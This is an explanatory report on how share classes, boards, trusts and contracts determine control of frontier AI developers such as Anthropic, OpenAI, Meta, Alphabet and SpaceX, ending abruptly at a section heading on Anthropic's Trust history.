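# How voting control and platform ownership shape control over frontier AI developers

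## Shares, votes, boards and contracts: the ways to control a company

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The leading American ones in December 2026 are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet; Meta; and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI. Chinese companies follow close behind, and several publish their models for anyone to download. A small number of people and organizations can direct these companies, including founders whose shares carry extra votes, a trust and a nonprofit that choose directors, and large technology firms that own a developer outright or supply it with money and computers.

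Company law mostly determines how people can control a company. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules matter most. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, but the basic roles of shareholders and directors differ little from state to state.

### What shareholders, directors and chief executives decide

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors manages a company's business or directs those who manage it, unless the statute or the company's charter (its founding document, formally the certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. Every state has an equivalent rule, according to an open casebook on H2O, an online library of legal textbooks. Shareholders have no general right to vote on operations. If they dislike the strategy, their main remedy is to elect other directors.

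The board's decisions include setting long-term plans and hiring and firing executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, an official guide from the State of Delaware. No statute sets out what a chief executive may decide alone. The bylaws (the company's internal rules) or a board resolution set officers' duties, so these vary between companies and the board can change them. Boards meet occasionally while executives work every day, and most decisions never reach the directors. At OpenAI, even the initial judgement that a model is safe enough to release belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate, Stokel-Walker reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026).

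Rodrigues (2024), in *The Hidden Logic of Shareholder Democracy*, sorts shareholder votes into four kinds. Shareholders elect directors and can amend the bylaws on their own initiative. They cast nonbinding advisory votes on matters such as executive pay. They must approve fundamental changes, such as a merger or a new charter provision, but the board must propose them first. And they can approve deals in which a director or a large shareholder has a conflict of interest, which makes those deals harder to attack in court.

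Different decisions also require different levels of support. A bylaw amendment needs a majority of the votes cast, provided that holders of half the shares take part, so just over a quarter of all shares can be enough. In director elections, the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. A merger normally needs the votes of more than half of all existing shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Someone with just over half the votes can therefore elect an ordinary board and block any merger, but cannot make the company merge or release a product unless the directors agree.

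The Delaware Code also lets a charter give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and only that class can then remove them without cause. A class may consist of a single share. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit parent both get their power over the board from such classes.

### How money and votes come apart

A share normally combines an economic interest, which is a claim on part of the company's profits and sale value, with voting power, which is the portion of votes its holder can cast. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter gives each share one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, so by default a holder's voting power rises with their economic interest. AI developers have used the charter exception freely.

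When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. Each share carries one vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary filing for the sale, also provides for one special share, which belongs to a company that the seven co-founders formed. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits.

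Amazon and Google, by contrast, hold Class N shares in Anthropic. These have the same economic rights as the public's shares but no votes except where the law requires them, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). (OpenAI's Class N shares are unrelated; its nonprofit parent uses them to appoint the board.) By Lichtenberg's figures, each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, and 847 million shares make up about 5% of the company. So the founders together have roughly a tenth of the economic interest but a majority of the general votes.

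OpenAI separates financial stakes from voting power in another way. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at 27% and that of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, at 26%, but only the Foundation appoints the board.

Nasdaq defines a "controlled company" as one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors (US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2009). Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors or an independent pay committee, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*. Anthropic and SpaceX both describe themselves as controlled companies in their filings.

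Half the votes is a convenient threshold, but a stockholder can control a company with fewer. When judging deals with a conflict of interest, Delaware law also treats stockholders as controlling if they have the right to choose most of the board, or if they hold at least a third of the votes and have managerial authority that gives them power equivalent to a majority owner's. A founder who is also chief executive could meet the second test with well under half the votes.

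### Directors' duties and the public benefit corporation

Directors owe the company a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for its interests rather than their own, and a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide. Courts enforce both with restraint. Under the business judgment rule, they let a decision stand, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith. In an ordinary company, directors have wide discretion over how to seek profit, but the duty of loyalty still requires them to consider which lawful and ethical course will serve shareholders best.

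Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in the charter. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

The duty is weaker than it sounds because the public cannot sue to enforce it. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

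Listing means a shareholder needs to hold much less to qualify. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, which a fund or a rich individual could afford. OpenAI had not listed by July 2026, when Dina reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026) that it might do so in 2027. Only the 2% test applies to an unlisted company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's equity was worth about $140 billion at the end of 2025. If that was 26% of the company, 2% was worth more than $10 billion.

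A shareholder who clears the threshold must then overcome a safe harbour, a rule that shields directors from liability. Directors satisfy the duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company come under the Revlon doctrine, which focuses on getting the best price. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that Revlon does not set the standard of conduct for PBC directors, because the statute requires them to weigh price against other considerations. The shareholders who sued still lost because they had not alleged facts that could overcome the safe harbour. PBC status therefore allows directors to forgo profit for the public's benefit, but leaves that choice almost entirely to them.

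### Formal, contractual and practical control

Votes and board seats give formal control. Supply, licence and financing terms give contractual control if the company cannot break them without paying damages or losing something it needs. Whoever provides staff, capital or computing power that the company cannot do without has practical control, even if no document gives them a say.

The strongest contractual tool is the veto right, which lets its holder block a listed decision without a majority of votes. Under the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, a company may promise a shareholder not to take specified actions without that shareholder's consent, as long as the promise does not contradict the charter. Outsiders may never see the terms. An earlier version of Anthropic's charter gave the director elected by its outside investors something close to a veto. *Anthropic's corporate structure*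 (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that certain matters needed approval from either that director or 61% of the board, and that the list of those matters was in an agreement Anthropic kept secret.

Other contracts give control less directly. A cloud provider can influence a developer without holding a vote if its contract sets how much computing power the developer gets, and when. An investor can pay in instalments and attach conditions to each one. A licence can entitle a partner to a developer's future models, including ones the developer would rather keep to itself.

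Practical control is the hardest kind to see in advance because it becomes visible only in a crisis. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, which it had the formal right to do. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors behind it were on their way out. Still, this kind of power depends on threats that would also hurt those who make them. Employees have to be willing to leave, and a supplier has to be willing to lose a customer.

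### The decisions at stake

At an AI developer, control matters chiefly for seven decisions:

- the training budget, meaning how much to spend on the next model;
- computing power: which chips and data centres to buy or rent, and how to divide them between research, safety work and paying customers;
- the release or delay of a finished model;
- safety policy, including which tests a model must pass and what happens when it fails one;
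- permitted uses, meaning what customers, governments among them, may do with the model;
- open or closed weights: whether to publish the model's parameters for download, a step that nobody can reverse once others have copies;
- dismissal of the chief executive.

By default, the board is responsible for all seven, but it delegates much of the work on the first six to executives. Shareholders do not vote directly on any of them, but they can pass an advisory resolution or change the directors.

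If a developer's own testers think a finished model is dangerous, the first person who can withhold it is usually the chief executive. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or the alternate decides. If the decision is to withhold the model, the matter may well end there.

If the chief executive wants to go ahead with a release, a majority of the board's directors can order a delay and dismiss an executive who ignores the order. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit parent can also halt a release, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker notes. Anthropic's prospectus is less explicit. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no clear mandate that such decisions go to the board. The gap is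 probably smaller than it sounds, since the statute already gives the board authority over the whole business. A more serious worry is that the directors may not hear about the danger before the release.

Whoever chooses the directors also has power over the company. The OpenAI Foundation can remove every director of the commercial company, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can remove four of seven. Neither needs other shareholders' support. But new directors need time to take their seats, inform themselves and vote, and the company may release a model before they can act.

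A board that wants revenue can also use its formal control to release a model, overruling a chief executive who is holding it back. PBC status helps cautious directors because they can defend a delay as part of the balance the law requires them to strike. A shareholder with a large enough stake could sue directors for withholding the model or for releasing it, but the directors could invoke the same safe harbour in either case.

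Contracts mostly influence release decisions through terms agreed beforehand. If a partner's licence covers new models, the developer may have to give the partner a model that it is keeping from the public. Anyone with a veto over releases would have to consent before a launch. If the next instalment of funding depends on a launch, delay becomes expensive, and executives will know this when they read the model's test results.

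Engineers, cloud suppliers and investors cannot give the chief executive orders, but at any stage each can press for or against a launch by making the other option too damaging to choose. Engineers can refuse to ship the model, or leave for a rival if the company will not ship it. A cloud supplier can decline to provide the capacity a launch needs. Investors can stay out of the next funding round.

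### Who holds control at the main developers

At Google DeepMind and Meta, the AI work is done inside a platform company, a large firm whose cloud, operating system, social network or marketplace other businesses depend on. Control of that work therefore depends on votes in Alphabet and Meta, whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have set out new arrangements since October 2025. Anthropic describes its arrangements in its October 2026 filing, and SpaceX describes its own in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general describes the OpenAI Foundation's power over OpenAI's board.

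| Developer | Who elects the board | Who holds most votes | Platform company as owner, supplier or partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; a general shareholder vote fills the other seats | The seven co-founders, with 50.1% of general votes through one share | No owner; Amazon and Google are business partners with non-voting shares |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director | On directors, the Foundation alone | No owner; Microsoft has a stake of about 27% |
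| SpaceX (xAI) | Holders of ten-vote Class B shares elect a majority; Class A and Class B together elect the rest | Elon Musk | SpaceX itself owns xAI |

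## Founders with extra votes at Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and elsewhere

Founders can control a company while owning little of it if it has dual-class shares, which carry different numbers of votes. The public buys shares with one vote each, and the founders keep another class, usually with ten votes each and the same claim on profits. Companies that add a class with no votes are still called dual-class. Ten-vote shares give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin a joint majority at Alphabet. Elon Musk has an even larger majority at SpaceX.

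### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of a company, all in shares with k votes each, and everyone else owns one-vote shares. The founder then has kf votes for every 1 − f votes that the others have, so the founder's voting power is

kf / (kf + 1 − f).

A founder who owns 13% of a company through shares with ten votes each, while all other shares have one, holds 1.3 votes for every 0.87 held by others, or about 60% of the total (1.3 / 2.17). If a founder owns a fraction f of the company and each of the founder's shares has k votes, a majority requires kf to exceed 1 − f, which means f must exceed 1 / (k + 1). At ten votes a share, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1% of the company.

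The formula assumes that the founder holds every high-vote share and no ordinary ones, that all shares have the same economic rights, and that there are no non-voting shares. If non-voting shares make up a fraction n of the company, the share of the company that the founder must exceed falls to (1 − n) / (k + 1). When 45% of the shares have no vote, as at Alphabet, this threshold is 5%.

High-vote shares normally turn into ordinary ones when their holder sells them to an outsider, so founders lose voting power when they sell. They also lose it when the company issues new voting shares. But if other holders of high-vote shares sell, the remaining founder's percentage of the vote goes up.

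### Voting power at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta fits the simple formula most closely. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. *Meta AGM Results*, by the newsletter writer corpgov, reports that Zuckerberg has 3.42 billion votes, citing Meta's proxy statement, the document a listed company sends to shareholders before a meeting. The attendance figures in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) imply a total of about 5.62 billion votes, so Zuckerberg has about 61%. Under the formula, that corresponds to an economic interest of about 13%. He could sell roughly a third of his shares and still have a majority of the votes.

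Meta has no non-voting shares because other shareholders stopped it from creating them. The company proposed them in 2016 so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth without losing control. His votes were enough to pass the proposal, but other shareholders sued in Delaware, and Meta dropped the plan in September 2017, days before he was due to testify.

Alphabet has Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten, and Class C shares with none. Alphabet (2026) reports in its proxy statement that Page held 27.4% of the votes on 6 April 2026 and Brin held 25.3%, a combined 52.7%. Neither has a majority alone, so the other shareholders would decide if the two disagreed.

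Page and Brin's voting shares make up only 6.2% of all Alphabet shares, but that is enough for control because Class C shares have no votes. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, Class B as a whole makes up 6.9% of the shares and has 58.9% of the votes. If each Class C share had one vote, Class B would have only about 43%, and the founders would need other shareholders' support for a majority. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which dilutes all shareholders' economic interest without diluting their voting power.

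Musk owns far more of his company. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its preliminary prospectus of 3 June, he would have 82.3% of the votes after the listing if the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares, which they did in full (SpaceX, 2026). His stake at the end of June was 48.4%, according to Reuters' *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026), counting 350 million shares that he can acquire through options and 1.3 billion restricted shares that he can already vote.

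Musk holds nearly half of SpaceX's shares, so he would be hard to outvote even if each share had one vote. The charter's protections matter mainly if his stake shrinks. Holders of ten-vote Class B shares, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors (rounded up) as long as any Class B share exists. So whoever holds most of Class B chooses most of the board, even if the class comes to hold only a small part of the total vote. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he holds most of that class.

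| Company | Votes per share | Founders' voting power | Founders' economic interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Class A: 1; Class B: 10 | Zuckerberg: about 61% | About 13% |
| Alphabet | Class A: 1; Class B: 10; Class C: 0 | Page: 27.4%; Brin: 25.3% | 6.2% together, not counting any Class C shares |
| SpaceX | Class A: 1; Class B: 10 | Musk: 82.3% | 48.4%, counting options and restricted shares |

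### Palantir's founder share and DeepSeek's majority owner

With ten-vote shares, control still depends loosely on ownership. Palantir, a data-analysis company that listed in 2020, made it depend on ownership much less. Its founders, Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen, have a special Class F stock whose number of votes adjusts to bring their combined voting power to just under 50%. This applies as long as they keep a minimum combined holding, which the company set at 100 million shares when it listed. Just under half the votes is enough for control in practice because some shareholders never vote.

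Palantir fixes the founders' voting power and lets k, the number of votes per founder share, vary. To have half the votes with a fraction f of the company, founders need k = (1 − f) / f, which is 19 votes per share at 5% of the company and 99 at 1%. The founders can sell shares without losing voting power until their holding falls to the required minimum.

Others have copied the idea. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve this kind of voting control for its founders, who now have it through their special share.

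Liang Wenfeng has not needed special shares to control DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open models that he founded. In early 2025, company records showed that he held about 84% of the company, mostly through other entities. High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded, provided the money. An owner with that large a stake can choose the directors under ordinary rules. A company like DeepSeek also has no listed share price to fall and few outside shareholders who could object or sue.

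### What outside shareholders have voted for

Some shareholders at Meta and Alphabet regularly propose giving every share one vote. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces one such proposal, which calls for the board to take all practicable steps towards equal voting, ideally by phasing out the extra votes within seven years.

At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, the equal-vote proposal received 26.5% of the votes cast for or against it. Subtracting Zuckerberg's votes from those against raises support to 85.2%, according to corpgov. Many outside shareholders did not vote, but even counting all of them as opposed, the proposal had the support of about 60% of the votes Zuckerberg did not hold.

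The same request received 31.1% support from Alphabet's shareholders in June 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that support without Class B was 95.9%. It calls its method conservative, but for this proposal the method gives the highest possible figure because it assumes that every Class B share counted against the proposal. If any Class B holder voted in favour, those votes are wrongly credited to outsiders. A safer calculation, which removes only Page and Brin's votes and assumes that both opposed the change, puts support at about 79% of the remaining votes cast.

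The founders' votes also decided some questions about pay and disclosure. Among Meta's other shareholders, 87.3% of votes favoured an annual vote on executive pay and 64.7% favoured publishing vote results by share class. Both proposals failed. Alphabet's executive pay won 80.75% approval in an advisory vote, but approval was an estimated 40.7% excluding Class B shares.

By contrast, all the AI proposals on the Meta and Alphabet ballots would have failed even with one vote per share, because outside shareholders mostly rejected them too. A proposal for a report on oversight of the data used in AI won 32.9% of the votes outside Zuckerberg's control at Meta and an estimated 37.6% of those outside Class B at Alphabet. A proposal to write AI oversight into the charter of Alphabet's audit committee won only an estimated 11.5% of the votes outside Class B. These were modest requests for reports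 and oversight, so the votes are weak evidence of how shareholders would treat a proposal to delay a dangerous model. But they are no evidence that outside shareholders are more cautious about AI than the founders.

Even if the proposal for equal voting had won a majority, it would not have ended the founders' control, because it was only a request to the board, and the founders can replace the board's members.

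At SpaceX, shareholders would struggle to get such a proposal on the ballot. The proposer, alone or in a group, must have held at least 3% of the voting shares for six months, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price. The proposer must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. All holders except Musk have less than 18% of the votes between them, so nobody can meet this requirement without soliciting Musk. A 3% minimum also applies to shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf. The Meta investors who sued over non-voting shares did not have to meet such a minimum.

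Investors objected to SpaceX's terms before it listed. Fortune (2026) reports that investment officials had written to oppose a set of provisions, all of which then appeared in the company's public filing. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, asked for a single class of voting shares, or at least a time limit on the extra votes, in its letter of 9 June, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). SpaceX listed three days later with Musk's control intact. Investors could still have declined to buy, but the offering raised $85.7 billion, according to Reuters.

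### AI spending and the limits of market pressure

At an ordinary company, shareholders who consider AI spending reckless can threaten to replace the directors, and the threat alone may restrain management. A founder with a majority of the votes does not face that threat.

Alphabet's capital spending, much of it on data centres, rose from $32.3 billion in 2023 to $91.4 billion in 2025. The company could afford this because its net income was $132.2 billion in 2025. Barchart (2026) reports that at Meta's 2026 meeting, Zuckerberg set out plans for AI in the company's apps and advertising, personal and business agents, and AI hardware. Shareholders rejected all ten shareholder proposals at the same meeting.

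SpaceX has less money to spare. It lost $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026, and it warned investors in its prospectus that its AI business would need several years of investment before producing steady profits. When it published its first results as a listed company in August, its shares fell because of capital spending, according to Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots*. But Reuters reports that the shares rose 30% in the first part of August, after falling nearly 33% by the end of July.

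Outside shareholders may want the right to remove a founder while supporting the founder's current plans. The equal-vote results therefore don't show that they want to stop the spending, and neither Meta's nor Alphabet's 2026 ballot included a proposal to cap it. If these shareholders later change their minds, the founders' extra votes will prevent them from acting on it.

A falling share price can still influence a founder who cannot be outvoted. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, head of the investment firm Altimeter, published *Time to Get Fit*, an open letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff and capital spending and to limit Meta's investment in the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds, to $5 billion a year. That week Meta reported poor results and its shares fell by about a quarter in one day. Two weeks later the company announced 11,000 layoffs. But Zuckerberg kept investing in the metaverse,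 his main bet. The division responsible for it lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and more in each of the next two years.

### Research on dual-class companies

Most research on extra votes examines whether they help or harm shareholders. In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) listed American dual-class companies from the mid-1990s to 2002. On average, insiders had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic interest. Because the two differed, the researchers could estimate the effect of each on a company's value, measured by comparing its market value with the book value of its assets. Value rose with insiders' economic interest and fell with their voting power.

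Companies that adopt extra votes may already differ from others, so that pattern need not mean that the votes reduce value. To address this, Gompers and colleagues used traits that current performance could not affect, such as whether a company was named after a person, to predict which companies would have dual-class shares. Estimates based on these predictions were similar in size but statistically weaker.

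*Incentives vs. Control* (2004), an earlier version of their study, found that companies invested less as insiders' voting power rose, and suggested that secure managers avoid effort and risk. That explanation for the average result does not fit AI founders, who are investing enormous sums, though the result itself may still apply to them.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) matched dual-class companies that listed in the United States between 1980 and 2015 with similar single-class ones. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly at first, but on average the premium disappeared six to nine years after listing. The gap between insiders' votes and their economic interest also tended to widen over time. Google listed in 2004 and Facebook, now Meta, in 2012, so they are long past that age, while SpaceX is new to the market. The average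 is a weak guide to any one of these companies, as Alphabet's recent profits illustrate.

Lichtenberg reports data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, that look better for founders. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class. So did 41% of all newly listed companies, up from about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

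Ritter's returns cover three years, which is too short to show the decline that Cremers and colleagues found, so the two findings do not conflict. The returns also do not establish that extra votes caused the better performance. Investors compete hardest for shares in the most promising companies, which lets the founders of those companies demand the most control. They might have done just as well with one vote per share.

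### Whether anyone should be able to remove the founder

Defenders of extra votes usually argue that they protect long-term projects from shareholders who want quick profits. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, cite Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway, Michael Dell at Dell, and Page and Brin at Alphabet as successful builders with dual-class control. They also argue that critics misread *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, a 1932 book by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means on which many of those critics rely. In their reading, Berle and Means mainly feared scattered ownership, which lets a hired manager with no shares run a company unchecked. Sonnenfeld and Tian argue that a controlling founder fills the gap scattered owners leave.

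The list of successful founders is weak evidence, since it would be just as easy to list founders who failed. The argument about scattered ownership is better, but its strength depends on how much of the company the founder owns. Suppose a project would reduce a company's value by $10 billion but bring its founder $2 billion in private benefits, perhaps by helping another business the founder owns. A founder with 13% of the company would lose $1.3 billion on the shares and still gain $700 million overall. A founder with 48% would lose $4.8 billion on the shares, more than the private benefits, and so would have good reason to refuse. On this measure, Musk's incentives at SpaceX are better than Zuckerberg's at Meta.

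Musk, however, has more potential conflicts of interest. SpaceX's charter leaves him free to own competing businesses and to pursue some business opportunities outside the company. SpaceX also expects to keep working with Tesla, which he runs, and it bought xAI while he controlled both companies.

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) accepts that a founder's talent may justify control when a company lists, but objects to control that never expires. The founder may become less suited to the job with age or as the industry changes, and the founder's stake often shrinks, which weakens the incentive to run the company well. Founders are unlikely to give up control at the right moment, because they would lose all its private benefits and receive only a fraction of any rise in the company's value. One of the paper's examples is Sumner Redstone, who still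 controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties, during a court dispute over his mental capacity.

With frontier AI, a founder's mistake could also hurt people who own no shares, and studies of company value do not measure that harm. A founder who cannot be outvoted can hold back a dangerous model and accept the lost revenue without fear of dismissal, or release it and replace any directors who object. Extra votes make safety depend more heavily on one person's judgement. Equal voting would make the founder removable, but only by shareholders, most of whom voted against even modest proposals on AI oversight in 2026.

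Control can also pass to someone new without any say from the public shareholders, who hold Class A shares. SpaceX lets holders of Class B shares transfer them to certain relatives and entities without losing the extra votes. SpaceX also warned investors in its prospectus that if Musk sold enough of his Class B shares, another Class B holder could gain the power to elect most of the board.

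## Anthropic's trust and its founders' special share

Whoever holds most of the votes at Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX can also choose most of the directors. At Anthropic, the co-founders hold a majority of the votes on general matters, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) elects four of the seven directors. The other three are elected by a general shareholder vote, which the founders control. The Trust dates from 2023, and the founders' voting control took effect when Anthropic listed in November 2026.

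### The five classes of shares

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F | A company of seven co-founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of general votes | None |
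| T | The Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes four directors; no general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | None |

General votes cover almost everything shareholders decide, including shareholder proposals. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns investors in its filing that Class A holders usually cannot affect the result. If the company issues more Class A shares, each one carries a smaller part of the 49.9%, but the founders' 50.1% stays the same. Unlike Zuckerberg at Meta, the founders need no minimum combined stake to keep their majority.

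Class N shares keep the largest outside investors out of general votes. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. Google and six other technology companies bought Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company into its Public Benefit Fund as Class N shares. When a holder sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain votes. The added votes reduce the voting weight of other Class A holders but not that of the founders' special share.

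Employees' Class E shares have the narrowest voting rights, covering what Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, calls "specified protections". These rights could still be decisive in a conflict between the founders and the Trust.

### How the founders use their share

Founder LLC, the company that owns the Class F share, has seven members: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Chris Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call Mann a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

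A majority of the members decides how to vote the share, so four founders can direct 50.1% of the general votes over the objections of the other three. Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares before the listing. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares, an estimate based on the size of the Public Benefit Fund and the number of shares sold at the listing. Four founders who together own about 5% of the company can therefore outvote everyone else.

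When all seven agree, their own Class A votes come on top of the 50.1%. They sold 23.65 million shares in the offering, according to *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a guide by the consumer finance site Financer, which leaves them about 1.66 billion. Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund together own about a third of the company in Class N shares, so there are at most about 12.3 billion Class A shares. The founders' total share of the general vote is then at least

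50.1% + 49.9% × (1.66 / 12.3) ≈ 57%.

The true figure is a little higher because other companies also hold Class N shares and Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The extra seven points make no difference to an ordinary vote, which the Class F share wins by itself, but they would help the founders if a decision needed more than a simple majority.

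If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 60% of Class A votes are in favour. Then 60% of the Class F votes also count in favour, and the proposal passes. Public shareholders can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders have no majority. With seven founders, a yes-or-no vote can deadlock only if someone abstains or has left.

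The Class F share lapses after Founder LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. This sunset clause sets no date, and most of the founders are in their thirties or forties, so the share could last for decades.

By the end of that time, the founders' voting control might rest on very little ownership. According to Lichtenberg, a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in the Class F vote. That would leave 4.8 million of an initial 240 million shares. If only three founders remained, two would form a majority and could direct 50.1% of the general votes while owning about 0.05% of the company.

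Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would cut the founders' combined stake from about 9% of the company to less than 2%. That would weaken their financial incentive to run the company well, though less so if they care about the charities that receive the shares. Anthropic would then have to rely more on the founders' judgement and reputation than on their money to keep them careful.

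### The board after the founders leave

Once the Class F share lapses, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, each with three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report republished by KSL. Shareholders will then vote on only about a third of the seats each year. Many companies once adopted staggered boards like this to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually.

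The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so the Trust will still be able to choose four of the seven directors. A hostile bidder who won every general vote could take only the other three seats. If Anthropic spreads those seats evenly across the three groups, winning all three would take three annual meetings.

If the founders left, public shareholders would gain the most influence over matters such as mergers and shareholder proposals, where a majority of Class A votes would normally be enough. No other group would rival the Trust's influence on the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and the Trust to run it once enough of them have left.

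Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share ends or changes hands. KSL reports that even if a new holder had no duty to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protection is modest because those provisions are hard to enforce in court.

### The trustees and their powers

The Trust has five trustee seats, four of which were filled at the time of the listing. The trustees are separate from the four directors the Trust elects. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group that advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

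The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit, so a trustee can serve indefinitely but needs colleagues' support each year. Shareholders ordinarily have no vote on who serves.

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. It has four of the board's seven seats, but Zinner reports that one of the four requires an additional approval. Without that approval, the Trust could fill only three seats, too few to control the board.

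Anthropic states in its filing that neither the Trust nor its trustees have authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. Trustees can advise the company but cannot order it to delay a model or change its safety policy. The Trust does have some power to block major decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article by Theo Francis.

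KSL reports that the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, so Anthropic does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, which also receives advance notice of new trustees.

### From 2023 to the listing

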